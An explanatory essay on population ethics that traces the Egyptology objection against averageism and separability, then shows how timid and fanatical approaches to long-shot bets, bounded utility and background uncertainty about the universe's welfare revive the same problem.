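# The Egyptology objection: distant populations and the separability of value

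## What is the Egyptology objection, and why does it trouble averageism?

The Egyptology objection is an argument in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares worlds containing different people or different numbers of people. Philosophers first used it in the 1980s against averageism, the view that a world is better the higher the average welfare of the people in it. Averageism implies that whether a couple would improve the world by having a child depends partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which few philosophers have been willing to accept. Since 2013, philosophers have also raised the objection in another debate, about whether a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than a modest good for sure.

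An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than which, and an outcome is a complete history of the world, including the parts no choice affects. Totalism ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in them, while averageism ranks them by the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. When nobody knows how a choice will turn out, we choose a prospect, which assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and each state has some probability. A prospect's expected value is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

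Averageism is attractive partly because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for totalism's implication that a big enough population of people with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. Grill (2023) also points out in *The Sum of Averages* that a very high average means many people must be living great lives, whereas a huge total might only mean that there are a great many people.

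### From the Stone Age to Egypt

The objection began as an aside in McMahan's (1981) *Problems of Population Theory*, a review of a collection of essays. In that collection, L. W. Sumner had attacked averageism with the stock argument that killing everyone below the average would raise the average. Parfit had answered this argument in an unpublished 1973 draft by counting everyone who ever lives, including the dead. Killing someone with good years ahead then lowers the sum of welfare without changing the number of people, so the average falls. McMahan thought this reply cogent and called the resulting view the "timeless version" of averageism.

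Nobody can calculate an average over everyone who ever lives, so McMahan tried substitutes that are easier to work out, such as the average over people we have reliable information about. Suppose we can add either 100,000 people at welfare 5 or 1,000 people at welfare 50. If we have reliable information only about 10,000 living people, all at welfare 1, adding the smaller group gives the higher average, 5.45 against 4.64. If we then discover records of a million people from the recent past, also at welfare 1, adding the larger group gives the higher average, 1.36 against 1.05. Which group raises the average more therefore depends on historical research, a problem that arises a few paragraphs before the remark that later writers cite.

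That remark concerns the timeless version itself. Under it, whether someone should have a child now would depend on "how well off—and how numerous—people were in the Stone Age", and McMahan found it difficult to see why it should. The complaint was that these facts are irrelevant, not that they are missing, since other theories that judge acts by their consequences also need facts we can't get.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, moved the example to Egypt. He first imagined Eve and Adam living wonderful lives. Averageism implies that it would be worse if a billion billion other people also lived, each almost as happy, because they would lower the average. Parfit thought this absurd and then applied the same reasoning to any birth. The better the ancient Egyptians lived, the more likely it is that a new child lowers the average, yet "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our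 decision whether to have children". Parfit acknowledges a debt to McMahan in an endnote to that sentence.

McMahan's objection was in an endnote and easy to miss, while Parfit's Egyptian example became well known. Grill, writing almost forty years later, credits the point to Parfit alone. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, credit the objection to McMahan and the Egyptian example to Parfit, which fits the texts. Parfit himself had suggested the version of averageism that the objection defeats, as a way to rescue the view.

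### The child and the ten Egyptians

Suppose the world has ten people today, each at welfare 50, and a couple could have a child at welfare 40. The child's existence would not affect anyone else.

| Background | Average without the child | Average with the child | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one else ever lived | 50 | 49.1 | +40 |
| Ten ancient Egyptians at 20 | 35 | 35.2 | +40 |
| Ten ancient Egyptians at 60 | 55 | 54.3 | +40 |

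According to averageism, the child makes the world better if the Egyptians had hard lives and worse if they had good ones. According to totalism, the child adds 40 in every row.

The objection is about value, not evidence. Even a totalist could have good reason to study Egyptology before having a child, for example if old skeletons provided evidence about a hereditary disease. But in the table, the couple already know everything about the child's life and about everyone the child will meet, and averageism still requires them to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

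The principle behind the intuition is separability. Wilkinson states it for outcomes in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*: for any outcomes A, B and C, A is at least as good as B if and only if A combined with C is at least as good as B combined with C. Combining two outcomes means forming a history that contains the morally significant events of both, or exact counterparts of them. Let A be today's ten people plus the child, B today's ten people alone, and C the ten Egyptians at 20. Averageism violates separability because it ranks B above A but ranks A with C above B with C.

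The separability at issue here is across people. Separability across times is a different and worse principle. In *Population, separability, and discounting*, Broome compares two worlds in which exactly two people are alive at every moment, all equally well off, but people in one world live longer. Valuing the worlds one moment at a time makes them equally good, but most of us think the world with longer lives is better.

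The Egyptology objection also applies to views other than averageism. Maximin, the rule that the best outcome is the one whose worst-off person does best, ranks a world with a worst-off person at 40 above one with a worst-off person at 30. If we add one Egyptian at 10 to both, the two worlds tie. Many egalitarian views also fail, though less obviously. Some of them give each person a weight that depends on how many people are worse off, and Pivato's *Rank-additive Population Axiology* develops a general theory of this kind. In a simple version, the worst-off person gets weight 1, the next person 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Suppose we can give 1 unit of welfare to a living person at 40 or 3 units to a living person at 50. If they are the only two people who ever exist, the larger benefit counts for more, 1.5 to 1, so we should help the person at 50. If there was also an Egyptian at 45 who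 died thousands of years ago, the person at 50 drops to weight 1/4, and we should help the person at 40 instead, because the smaller benefit now counts for more, 1 to 0.75.

### What separability leaves standing

Wilkinson, citing work by Teruji Thomas (2022) and a theorem of Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), reports that if we accept separability in full, then under some further assumptions the axiology must be additive, meaning that the value of two outcomes combined is the sum of their separate values. The further assumptions are that only people's welfare matters and that the stock of possible outcomes is rich enough, together with anonymity (two outcomes with the same welfare levels are equally good, whoever has which life) and a one-person Pareto principle (if the same person is alone in two worlds, the world where that person is better off is better).

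Roughly, the argument starts from the Pareto principle, which ranks one-person worlds by that person's welfare. Separability lets us add the same population to both worlds without changing their ranking, so raising one person's welfare and leaving everyone else's alone improves any world. Similarly, if a world containing one person at 40 is better or worse than an empty world, adding a life at 40 makes the same difference in every world. Trade-offs are also fixed, so if two lives at 50 are better than one at 40 and one at 61, they are better whoever else exists. Anonymity makes these trade-offs the same for everybody. We can then give each life a number and rank worlds by the sum.

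Tarsney and colleagues also assume completeness (every pair of outcomes has a ranking) and continuity (tiny changes in welfare don't produce jumps in the ranking). Without continuity, a ranking can satisfy separability even if it can't be represented as a sum. For example, one refinement of maximin breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person, and so on upward. It satisfies separability for populations of a fixed size, but no sum of ordinary numbers reproduces its ranking.

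The result holds whenever the value of the world is the sum of the values of the lives in it, and the value of a life, g(w), rises with its welfare, w. Totalism sets g(w) equal to w. Critical-level views, as Thornley explains, subtract a positive constant from each person's welfare before summing, so that lives barely worth living no longer improve a population. With the constant at 45, the child in the table makes the world worse by 5, whatever happened in Egypt. Prioritarian views give more weight to benefits for people who are badly off, for instance by letting g be the square root of w. The child then adds about 6.3, again whatever happened in Egypt. Unlike egalitarianism, prioritarianism bases this extra weight on how badly off a person is in absolute terms, not relative to others.

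So the objection supports totalism less than totalists might hope. McMahan saw this in 1981 and left open how much refuting averageism would help totalism.

Another argument for additive views doesn't rely on the Egyptology objection, and might move someone who is untroubled by that objection. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) starts from people's prospects, with an example about Ann and Bob. Suppose there are two equally likely states of the world. Ann exists in only one of them, at welfare 1, and the choice makes no difference to her. Bob exists in both. Prospect f gives Bob 1 in the state with Ann and 7 in the other. Prospect g gives him 9 in the state with Ann and 1 in the other. Bob is better off with g, because both prospects give him a half chance of 1, but g gives him a half chance of 9 instead of 7. The expected total is also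 higher for g, at 5.5 against 4.5 for f. But the expected average is only 3 for g and 4 for f, because under g Bob gets his higher welfare in the state where Ann pulls the average down.

### Averaging over fewer people

The obvious repair is to leave the dead out of the average, and Parfit considered two ways of doing this. The first, which he attributes to unnamed "writers", averages over the people who live after we act. That brings back Sumner's problem, since killing all but the best-off would raise the average. The second avoids this by averaging over everyone alive now or in the future. But a disease could sterilise every nation except France, which has just enough of the antidote for itself. Billions of future people with good lives would then never exist, and the French would be slightly worse off without them. The average would still go up, because the French would have been the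 best-off people anyway, so this restricted view implies that the future with the disease is better.

The repair also doesn't address people who are distant in space. If the ten Egyptians instead lived today, on an island that nobody will ever visit or in another galaxy, every number in the table would apply again.

It also makes the ranking change with the date. Suppose the ten people at 20 are elderly islanders alive today, and the couple plan to have their child in thirty years, when the islanders will be dead but the other ten people will still be alive. Judged now, the plan is good because the child raises the average from 35 to 35.2. In thirty years the same plan will be bad because the child lowers the average from 50 to 49.1, even though nobody has learned anything new. An axiology should determine which of two complete histories is better, but under this one the ranking depends on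 when the judgment is made.

Grill's own theory is the most careful attempt to limit the average in time. It groups people by when their lives begin, say by year, takes the average lifetime welfare of each group, and adds the averages. The Egyptians have their own averages, which births today can't change. Because the groups don't depend on who is now alive, the ranking doesn't change over time. Grill proposes this only for future people.

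Tarsney and colleagues reply that being born at about the same time is a poor reason for one life to affect the value of another. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still need to know about her contemporaries in Egypt, across an ocean no one could cross. If animals count, a couple might want to avoid conceiving in a year when cicadas hatch. Their other objection is more damaging and involves only three people, i, j and k.

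In the first outcome, j and k are born in period one, at welfare 21 and 31, and i is born in period two, at 11. The periods' average welfare levels are 26 and 11, which sum to 37. In the second outcome, everyone is worse off by 1 and j is born in period two instead. The averages are now 30 and 15, which sum to 45. Grill's theory therefore ranks the second outcome higher, while averageism and totalism do not, because the same people exist in both outcomes and all of them are worse off in the second.

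### Accepting the dependence

A bolder averageist can say that the Egyptians do matter. Grill names Pressman (2015) as a rare defender of plain averageism, and also accepts that a life's value can depend to a limited extent on other lives. Suppose we set up a trust fund to benefit someone born in 2207, and then learn that the population that year will be double what we expected. Grill doesn't find it implausible that the benefit is worth half what we thought. If good future lives matter only collectively, as a fact about how well a generation does, then each life's contribution should depend on the others.

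That is a coherent position, but the dependence also extends to children who would suffer. In one of Parfit's cases, tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing, and will make any new children suffer slightly less. Having the children raises the average, so averageism favours having them. Averageism likewise implies that if enough ancient lives were terrible, creating a somewhat less terrible life today improves the world. The number of ancient lives matters too. Tarsney and Thomas show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that, with a large enough background population, averageism converges on a critical-level view.

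### Equality and variety

The strongest reply is that separability is false anyway, for reasons unrelated to averages. Pivato's theory can promote equality, and Grill cites another rank-based theory, from Asheim and Zuber (2014). But weighting by rank across all of history brings the objection back, as the example of the Egyptian at 45 showed. McMahan had anticipated this reply, arguing that a gap between a child and the child's contemporaries might matter, but that a gap between us and the remote past "hardly seems to matter".

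An egalitarian can respond by adopting a relational view, which Tarsney and colleagues describe. On this view, inequality is bad only between people who are related in some way, for example by trading with one another or belonging to the same political community. The view violates separability, because how much value a child adds can depend on how the neighbours are doing. But it doesn't make the Egyptians relevant, because nobody today has such a relationship with them. Tarsney and colleagues accept that someone moved by the original objection could consistently hold this view. The additivity theorem requires separability between all people, but the intuition about Egypt supports it only between people who have nothing to do with each other.

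Valuing variety gives another reason to doubt separability. Suppose it matters that the world contains many kinds of achievement, and that a first discovery is worth more than a repetition. Then if an ancient papyrus contained a proof that a mathematician has just published, the new proof would be worth less, and Egyptology would be relevant after all. That doesn't sound absurd, but it helps averageism very little, because the proof's value would depend on whether it was new, not on how happy the scribe was.

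## Why does refusing long-shot bets bring the objection back?

Totalism avoids the Egyptology objection when we know how each choice will turn out. Under uncertainty, though, a totalist also needs a way to rank prospects, and some popular ways of refusing long-shot bets make that ranking depend on how well ancient Egyptians lived.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) develop an argument from Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Suppose you are on your deathbed, holding a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on, so that after n trades you hold a ticket for 10^n years with probability 0.999^n. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts their probability by only 0.1%, so each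 looks well worth making. After 50,000 trades the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is below 1 in 10^21, so you will almost certainly die that night.

### The trilemma

Someone who turns down one of these trades, however large the new payoff, is timid. Timidity is the thesis that sometimes no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability. More exactly, however strictly we define "slight", there is some payoff x, some probability p and some slightly lower probability q such that, for every finite y, x with probability p is no worse than y with probability q.

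If a theory isn't timid, then on some definition of "slight", a big enough payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability. We can therefore take any sure good, lower its probability slightly, and raise the payoff enough to make the new prospect better. We can repeat this until the probability is as tiny as we like. If betterness is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last prospect is better than the first. The theory is then fanatical, which Beckstead and Thomas call "reckless", because for any sure good and any probability above zero, it ranks that probability of some large enough finite good as better. So every theory is timid, fanatical or non-transitive.

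The steps need not shrink so much that the probability approaches 1/2, say, without ever reaching it. Any definition of "slight" must count some range of numbers around 1/2 as close to it. Once the probability is in that range, one slight step takes it to 1/2 and another takes it below.

Beckstead and Thomas mostly set non-transitivity aside, though they accept that the paradox could reasonably make someone more confident in it. Francis, in *Summary*, asks how the last deal could fail to be better than the first if each deal is better than the one before.

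### Which theories are timid?

The most familiar timid theory is expected utility theory with bounded utility. Expected utility theory gives each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks prospects by expected utility, calculated the same way as expected value. But utility need not equal value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, a total utilitarian could use any increasing function of total welfare as the utility function. One such function is x/(x+100), which never reaches 1. If we apply it to years of happy life, the devil's fifth trade is worth making and the sixth isn't. You would stop with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years and refuse another 0.1% cut for any finite number of years. Without a ceiling, expected utility theory is fanatical, because for any probability p some payoff has more than 1/p times the utility of the sure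 good.

Other timid theories discount tiny probabilities. Ignoring every outcome whose probability is below some threshold doesn't work, since all of a prospect's outcomes may fall below it. Beckstead and Thomas propose a better version, "tail discounting", which ignores a prospect's extreme best and worst outcomes except to break ties. But then 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold are no better than one life with a probability just above it. Tail discounting also allows many long shots. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 can still be better than any sure good.

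Aversion to risk doesn't guarantee timidity. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory can give extra weight to a prospect's worse outcomes by replacing the probability p of a good payoff with a smaller number, r(p). If r(p) is p^2, a chance of one in a thousand counts as one in a million. But the gamble is still better than a sure good if its payoff has more than a million times the utility, so the theory remains fanatical unless utility has an upper limit.

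### The distant galaxy

Timidity may still look like the least bad of the three options. Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*, 2022) argues for fanaticism but concedes that refusing one of these trades might seem a minor drawback if doing so avoids fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas try to show that refusing long-shot bets has worse consequences. Suppose a timid theory implies that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Now suppose we change the 10% chance in steps, each of which multiplies the number saved by ten in the same 99% of the winning cases and lowers it by one in the other 1%. Every step looks like a clear improvement. But after 1,000 steps, we have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise save nobody, which the theory implies is no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000.

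Their next argument brings back the Egyptology objection. It compares three prospects for creating good lives:

| Prospect | Probability p | Probability q | Probability 1 − p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n lives | 0 | 0 |
| B | n lives | n lives | 0 |
| C | n + N lives | 0 | 0 |

B gives n lives with probability p + q, while C gives N lives with the slightly lower probability p. According to timidity, in some such cases C is not better than B, even though N is a trillion times n and p is more than a trillion times q.

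Now suppose the n lives in the first column would be in another galaxy. Our choice doesn't affect whether they exist, so A is what happens if we create nobody. B gives us a chance q of creating n lives, and C gives us a chance p of creating N lives. C therefore offers a trillion times as many lives as B, with more than a trillion times the probability, but a timid theorist still has to deny that C is better.

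A less extreme case uses the function x/(x+100), with n = 100,000, p = 50% and q = 0.1%. B then has an expected utility of 0.5005, while C's stays below 0.5 however large N is. So a one-in-a-thousand chance of creating 100,000 lives here ranks above an even chance of creating any number. If we remove the distant lives, B's expected utility falls to 0.001, and C is far better. A theory that ignores chances below a threshold gives a similar result if p is just below the threshold and p + q is just above it.

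*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) distinguishes the two premises. The first is that a much higher probability of many more happy lives is better than a much lower probability of fewer. The second, separability for prospects, is that a distant prospect does not affect which option is better if it is the same whichever option we choose. Kosonen restricts the second premise to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, because the unrestricted version conflicts with other plausible principles. Together the premises rule out timidity, and with transitivity they imply fanaticism.

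A defender of timidity could reply that separability is too strong, as egalitarians do in the debate about averageism. But Beckstead and Thomas don't rely on full separability. They allow that modest violations might be acceptable, and object to the size of this one. Discounting distant lives doesn't help much either, since it would also be strange if nearby people whom we can't affect had so much influence on how we rank our options. In Francis's version, that ranking depends on whether someone in the distant galaxy has tried to save n lives there.

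### When the background is certain

In the table, the distant lives exist in exactly the state in which C pays off. That is a peculiar coincidence, but bounded utility can produce a reversal without it. Suppose we can create 100 lives for sure or take a 40% chance of creating 1,000, and we know exactly how many people live elsewhere. With utility x/(x+100), where x is the number of lives in the whole world, the expected utilities are:

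| Distant lives | 100 lives for sure | 40% chance of 1,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.364 |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 10,000 | 0.99020 | 0.99046 |

We should take the sure thing if there are fewer than 100 distant lives and gamble if there are more, because the utility curve bends sharply near zero but is almost straight over short stretches further out. With 10,000 distant lives, the theory's ranking depends almost entirely on the expected number of new lives, which is 400 for the gamble and 100 for the sure thing.

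This reversal violates Background Independence, which Wilkinson states as follows: if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when we add the same certain outcome to both. In Wilkinson's argument, the added outcome is ancient Egypt. If a theory violates the principle, the amount of value in ancient Egypt can change which of two prospects is better, even though neither prospect affects Egypt. The Egyptology objection then applies even to people who accept totalism about outcomes. Like the couple in the averageist's case, they might need to consult an Egyptologist before choosing.

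Wilkinson gives expected utility theory with a concave or bounded utility function as an example of a theory that violates the principle. Most such functions do violate it, but the function 1 − e^(−x/k), for some positive constant k, does not. It has an upper bound of 1, and adding b distant lives multiplies every outcome's distance from that bound by the same factor, e^(−b/k), so no ranking changes. Its serious drawback is that it has no lower bound, so a tiny chance of enough suffering is worse than any fixed amount of suffering for sure, which is the mirror image of fanaticism.

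A utility function with both a floor and a ceiling can't satisfy Background Independence if totals can be any positive or negative number. Adding b to every total keeps every ranking the same only if it does no more than stretch and shift the utility scale. But the floor and the ceiling stay where they are, so the scale can't stretch or shift, and adding b would have to leave every utility unchanged. That is impossible if better outcomes always have higher utility.

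Tail discounting satisfies Background Independence when it uses unbounded total value, because a background that is known for certain adds the same amount to every outcome and doesn't change the probabilities. So Background Independence doesn't rule out every timid theory. The distant-galaxy case still applies to tail discounting and to the exponential function. Wilkinson also uses heavy-tailed uncertainty about the past to argue against theories that satisfy Background Independence.

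### Lingering doubt

Beckstead and Thomas give the clearest historical case, which they call "Lingering doubt". Everyone in a utopia has an extremely good life, and the historians have good records of an equally happy past. But they can't quite rule out some conspiracy theories, such as that an earlier generation falsified the records to spare its descendants the knowledge of a terrible past. The utopians can choose either a policy that modestly benefits everyone alive if the records are accurate, or one that gives a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theories are true.

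If utility has a ceiling, the policy for the few may be better. Suppose the world's total welfare is 1,000,000 if the records are accurate and 1,000 if they are false, and the chance that they are false is one in a thousand. The policy for everyone adds 1,000 units if the records are accurate, and the policy for the few adds 10 if they are false. With utility x/(x+100), the policy for the few raises expected utility about eight times as much as the policy for everyone, even though it raises expected welfare by 0.01 units and the policy for everyone raises it by 999.

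The case is awkward for timidity because timidity recommends a long shot in it. People adopt bounded utility largely to stop improbable possibilities from dominating their choices, but here an improbable possibility dominates because it is the only one in which the world's value is still far from the upper bound.

### Valuing only the difference we make

A natural reply is to apply the utility function only to the difference we make compared with doing nothing, rather than to the whole world. The 100 lives for sure then have a utility of 0.500 and the gamble has a utility of 0.364, however many people live elsewhere, and the utopians can ignore their ancestors.

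Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, object to this way of thinking, mainly as it applies to people who are averse to risk in the difference they make. They grant, for the sake of argument, that "doing nothing" is a clear enough baseline. In the following version of one of their cases, a fair coin decides how good the world will be:

| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
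|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Swing | 10 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

If we apply x/(x+100) to the differences, Steady scores 0.091 and Swing 0.087, so we should choose Steady. But Steady gives the world equal chances of 20 and 10, and Swing equal chances of 21 and 10. Swing stochastically dominates Steady, meaning that it is at least as likely as Steady to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. It is hard to see how someone who cares about the world could prefer Steady.

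In another case, two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does a small harm, say one worth a hundredth of a life. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and the two are linked so that if both donors choose them, exactly one succeeds. Both donors dislike risk in how much difference they each make, so both choose the safe project, and together they do 3.98 lives' worth of good. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives for certain.

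Greaves and colleagues add that ignoring tiny probabilities of making a difference leads to very similar problems. Maximising the expected difference avoids them, but it doesn't help the timid. The expected difference is the option's expected value minus that of doing nothing, so it ranks options exactly as expected value does. If value has no upper limit, that ranking is fanatical.

Greaves and colleagues don't conclude that wanting to make a difference is always wrong. People may want their own lives to be meaningful, and a donor whose gift almost certainly achieves nothing may feel that the sacrifice was pointless. But timidity is meant to be a view about which prospects are better, and Rio's wish to be the one who saves somebody doesn't make the world better. I think the reply works only for someone who gives up the aim of saying which prospects are better.

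### The costs of fanaticism

Fanaticism has serious problems of its own. The best known come from the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible payoff contributes 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every payoff is finite.

Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar gamble is a problem for every fanatical theory, even one that rejects expected values. Take any payoff x0. By fanaticism, there is a payoff x1 such that a 1/2 chance of x1 is better than getting x0 for sure, a payoff x2 such that a 1/4 chance of x2 is better than getting x1 for sure, and so on. Now consider a gamble that pays x1 with probability 1/2, x2 with probability 1/4, and so on. It is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of x2 and nothing otherwise, so it is better than getting x1 for sure. By the same reasoning,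 it is better than getting x2, x3 or any other payoff it could give for sure.

This brings two dominance principles into conflict. Under outcome-outcome dominance, A is at least as good as B if A would turn out at least as well as B in every state. The comparison between the whole gamble and a single chance of winning relied on this principle. Under prospect-outcome dominance, A is better than B if A is better than every possible outcome of B. Since the gamble is better than each of its outcomes, it would have to be better than itself. A fanatic must reject one of the principles, while the timid theories that Beckstead and Thomas examine are consistent with both.

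The conflict can also cost money. Kosonen, drawing on work by Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, imagines someone who holds a St Petersburg gamble with one extra happy life added to every payoff. After learning the result, this person would pay $100 to exchange it for a fresh, ordinary St Petersburg gamble, because that gamble is better than any finite payoff. Foreseeing this, the person would pay $50 now to prevent the offer, and so would pay to keep a gamble they already had.

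The other main problem with fanaticism is that it leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs. Fanaticism implies that, for any sure good, a tiny chance of some large enough finite payoff is better. The same chance of an infinite payoff is at least as good, so it is also better than the sure good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and who must divide their resources between building a finite utopia and looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search, and would keep searching as their hopes faded, unless they became completely certain of failure.

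In our situation, the practical effect may be smaller, because helping humanity survive and flourish might be the best way to promote both finite and infinite value. Even so, our reasons would change in strange ways. The main reason not to smoke might be to improve your chance of living until someone discovers how to make your life infinitely good, with lung cancer itself a minor consideration.

Believing that fanaticism is false may not be enough to escape these costs. Many philosophers think we should maximise expected utility when we are uncertain about moral theories, just as we do under other kinds of uncertainty. Suppose each theory we take seriously has a utility function, and we prefer one option to another whenever every theory ranks it higher. A theorem of John Harsanyi then implies that our own utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. A single theory with unbounded utility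 makes the whole sum unbounded, so even a small degree of belief in a fanatical theory makes us fanatics. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this could equally be a reason to reject that approach to moral uncertainty, perhaps in favour of following the theory we find most probable.

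## What does a vast and uncertain universe do to these choices?

Nobody knows how much welfare the rest of the universe contains, although most of the cases so far assumed we knew how many people lived elsewhere. Tarsney (2019) shows in *Exceeding Expectations* that this uncertainty can settle the choice between a gamble and a sure thing, even for people who disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

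### Comparing prospects level by level

Swing stochastically dominated Steady because it was at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. Under almost every decision theory, we should reject dominated options. If prospect A dominates prospect B, we can pair up equally likely states so that A's payoff is at least as good as B's in every pair. Someone who still preferred B would have to care which state brings a payoff, not just how good the payoff is.

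The principle's weakness is that it rarely applies. If the choice is between saving one life for certain and a 50% chance of saving 1,000, neither option dominates the other, because the first is more likely to save at least one life and the second is more likely to save at least two.

### How uncertainty creates dominance

Suppose a safe option adds 1 unit of welfare to the world, while a risky one adds 1,000 units with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing. Neither dominates. Now suppose we don't know the total welfare elsewhere, and that this total is independent of our choice and of the gamble's result. Let our probabilities for it follow a Laplace distribution with scale 100, which looks like two exponential curves back to back, here with their peak at zero. The chances of reaching various totals for the whole world are then:

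| World total of at least | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| −500 | 99.66645% | 99.66647% |
| 0 | 50.4975% | 50.5000% |
| 1 | 50.0000% | 50.0074% |
| 500 | 0.34% | 1.33% |

The gamble has a higher chance of reaching every level, including those not in the table, so it dominates. The margin is narrowest at low levels. For any total below zero, adding 1 unit for certain multiplies the chance that the world ends up below that total by e^(−1/100), which is 0.99005. The gamble multiplies that chance by just over 0.99, because it pays off one time in a hundred and the payoff almost certainly lifts the world above that total. The gamble therefore makes every such outcome slightly less likely than the certain unit does.

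At this scale, the gamble dominates only if its payoff is about 530 or more. If the payoff were 500, the gamble would multiply the chance of a very bad total by 0.99007, and the safe option would reduce that chance slightly more. The gamble would then not dominate, even though its expected value would be five times as high.

A normal distribution never produces dominance in this case, however wide it is, because its lower tail thins out faster and faster. With a standard deviation of 1,000, adding 1 unit for certain reduces the chance of a total below a given threshold by more than 1% if the threshold is more than about ten standard deviations below the mean. A gamble that wins one time in a hundred can't reduce that chance by more than 1%. Widening the distribution moves that threshold further out but doesn't remove it. Tarsney therefore requires "large tails", meaning tails at least as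 heavy as exponential ones, such as those of the Laplace distribution.

### Why expected value reappears

Each prospect can be drawn as a curve showing the chance of reaching at least each level of value. Without the background, the gamble's curve is 0.01 higher than the safe option's between levels 1 and 1,000, an area of 9.99. It is 0.99 lower between levels 0 and 1, an area of 0.99. The net area is 9, which equals the gamble's expected value (10) minus the safe option's (1).

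The same equality holds for any two prospects with finite expected values. Adding an independent background spreads the two areas along the scale, and parts of them cancel, but the net area stays the same. If one prospect dominates, its curve is never lower than the other's and sometimes higher, so the net area favours it. Adding a background can therefore make a prospect dominant only if it has the higher expected value.

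Tarsney's first theorem gives a sufficient condition for dominance. It uses the ratio of the area where the gamble is ahead to the area where it is behind. The gamble dominates if this ratio is greater than the largest factor by which the background's probability density changes over a distance equal to the spread of the payoffs. In our case the ratio is about 10, and a Laplace background meets the condition from a scale of about 433. The condition is not necessary, since the gamble also dominates at scale 100. Stretching any large-tailed background brings this largest factor down towards 1, so with enough background uncertainty, the prospect with the higher expected value always dominates.

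Dominance depends only on which totals are better, so it binds anyone who thinks more total welfare is always better, including people with bounded utility.

### Neither required nor forbidden

Tarsney tests how closely dominance follows expected value, using a Laplace distribution for the background value with 95% of its probability within 500 lives of the centre. An option causes one death with probability 1/2 and saves two lives with probability p. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.252. If the option might save 2,000 lives instead of two, the expected-value threshold falls to 0.00025, but the dominance threshold falls only to 0.003, which is twelve times as high.

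A second theorem shows that, for a given background, there is a probability below which no payoff is large enough to make a gamble dominate a sure good. If we reduce the scale in our worked case from 100 to 99, the 1/100 gamble stops dominating, even with an infinite payoff. With a Laplace background of scale s, a gamble must have a probability of at least about m/s to dominate a sure good of size m.

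Tarsney thinks our uncertainty about the universe should be at least around a billion lives wide. The probability threshold for a gamble to dominate saving one life for certain is then likely no higher than 1 in 10^9. Tarsney compares this with Nick Bostrom's estimate that a future civilisation could support 10^52 lives. A 1 in 10^30 chance of securing those lives has an expected value of 10^22 lives, but it doesn't dominate saving one person when the background uncertainty is a billion lives wide.

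On Tarsney's theory, an option is permissible if and only if no other option dominates it. Below the threshold, then, we may take the long shot or decline it, so fanaticism is neither required nor prohibited. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney argues that a general prohibition conflicts with three plausible principles: that betterness is never circular, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. The journal *Noûs* has since accepted Tarsney's paper on background uncertainty under the title *Expected Value, to a Point*, which describes the position well. Wilkinson, by contrast, uses the dominance theorem as part of an argument for fanaticism.

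How much freedom this position leaves depends on cosmology. Tarsney quotes the physicist Brian Greene's remark that, in many models of the early universe, the region we can access is tinier in comparison with the whole cosmos than a sand grain is in comparison with our planet. The ratio by volume is more than 10^30. If our uncertainty about welfare grows in proportion, the threshold could fall below 1 in 10^30, and we would have to take Bostrom's long shot. Tarsney accepts that dominance may require gambles that seem absurd, but argues that we should then revise our intuitions, because the case for dominance is stronger.

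### Does our uncertainty have the right shape?

Tarsney's most concrete argument adapts the Drake equation, a formula for estimating the number of civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying several factors. The number of beings with welfare is the number of galaxies, times the average number of stars per galaxy, times the populations per star, times the generations each population lasts, times the individuals in each generation. Multiplying this by average welfare, which could be positive or negative, gives total welfare.

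Uncertainty about the number of galaxies is enough to produce heavy tails. Nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe, even if it is finite. Under one prior proposed by cosmologists, the chance that the universe exceeds a given size falls only a hundredfold when that size grows a thousandfold, which is much slower than an exponential tail would fall.

We could also be unsure which distribution is right. Suppose we are almost certain that the background is normal with a standard deviation of 1,000, but give a one-in-a-billion chance to a Laplace distribution of scale 1,000. Far enough into the tails, the Laplace part accounts for nearly all the remaining probability, and the 1/100 gamble for 1,000 units dominates again. To avoid large tails, we would have to be completely certain that every distribution with large tails is wrong. This argument establishes only the shape of the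 tails, though, and the threshold for long shots also depends on the width of the bulk of the distribution.

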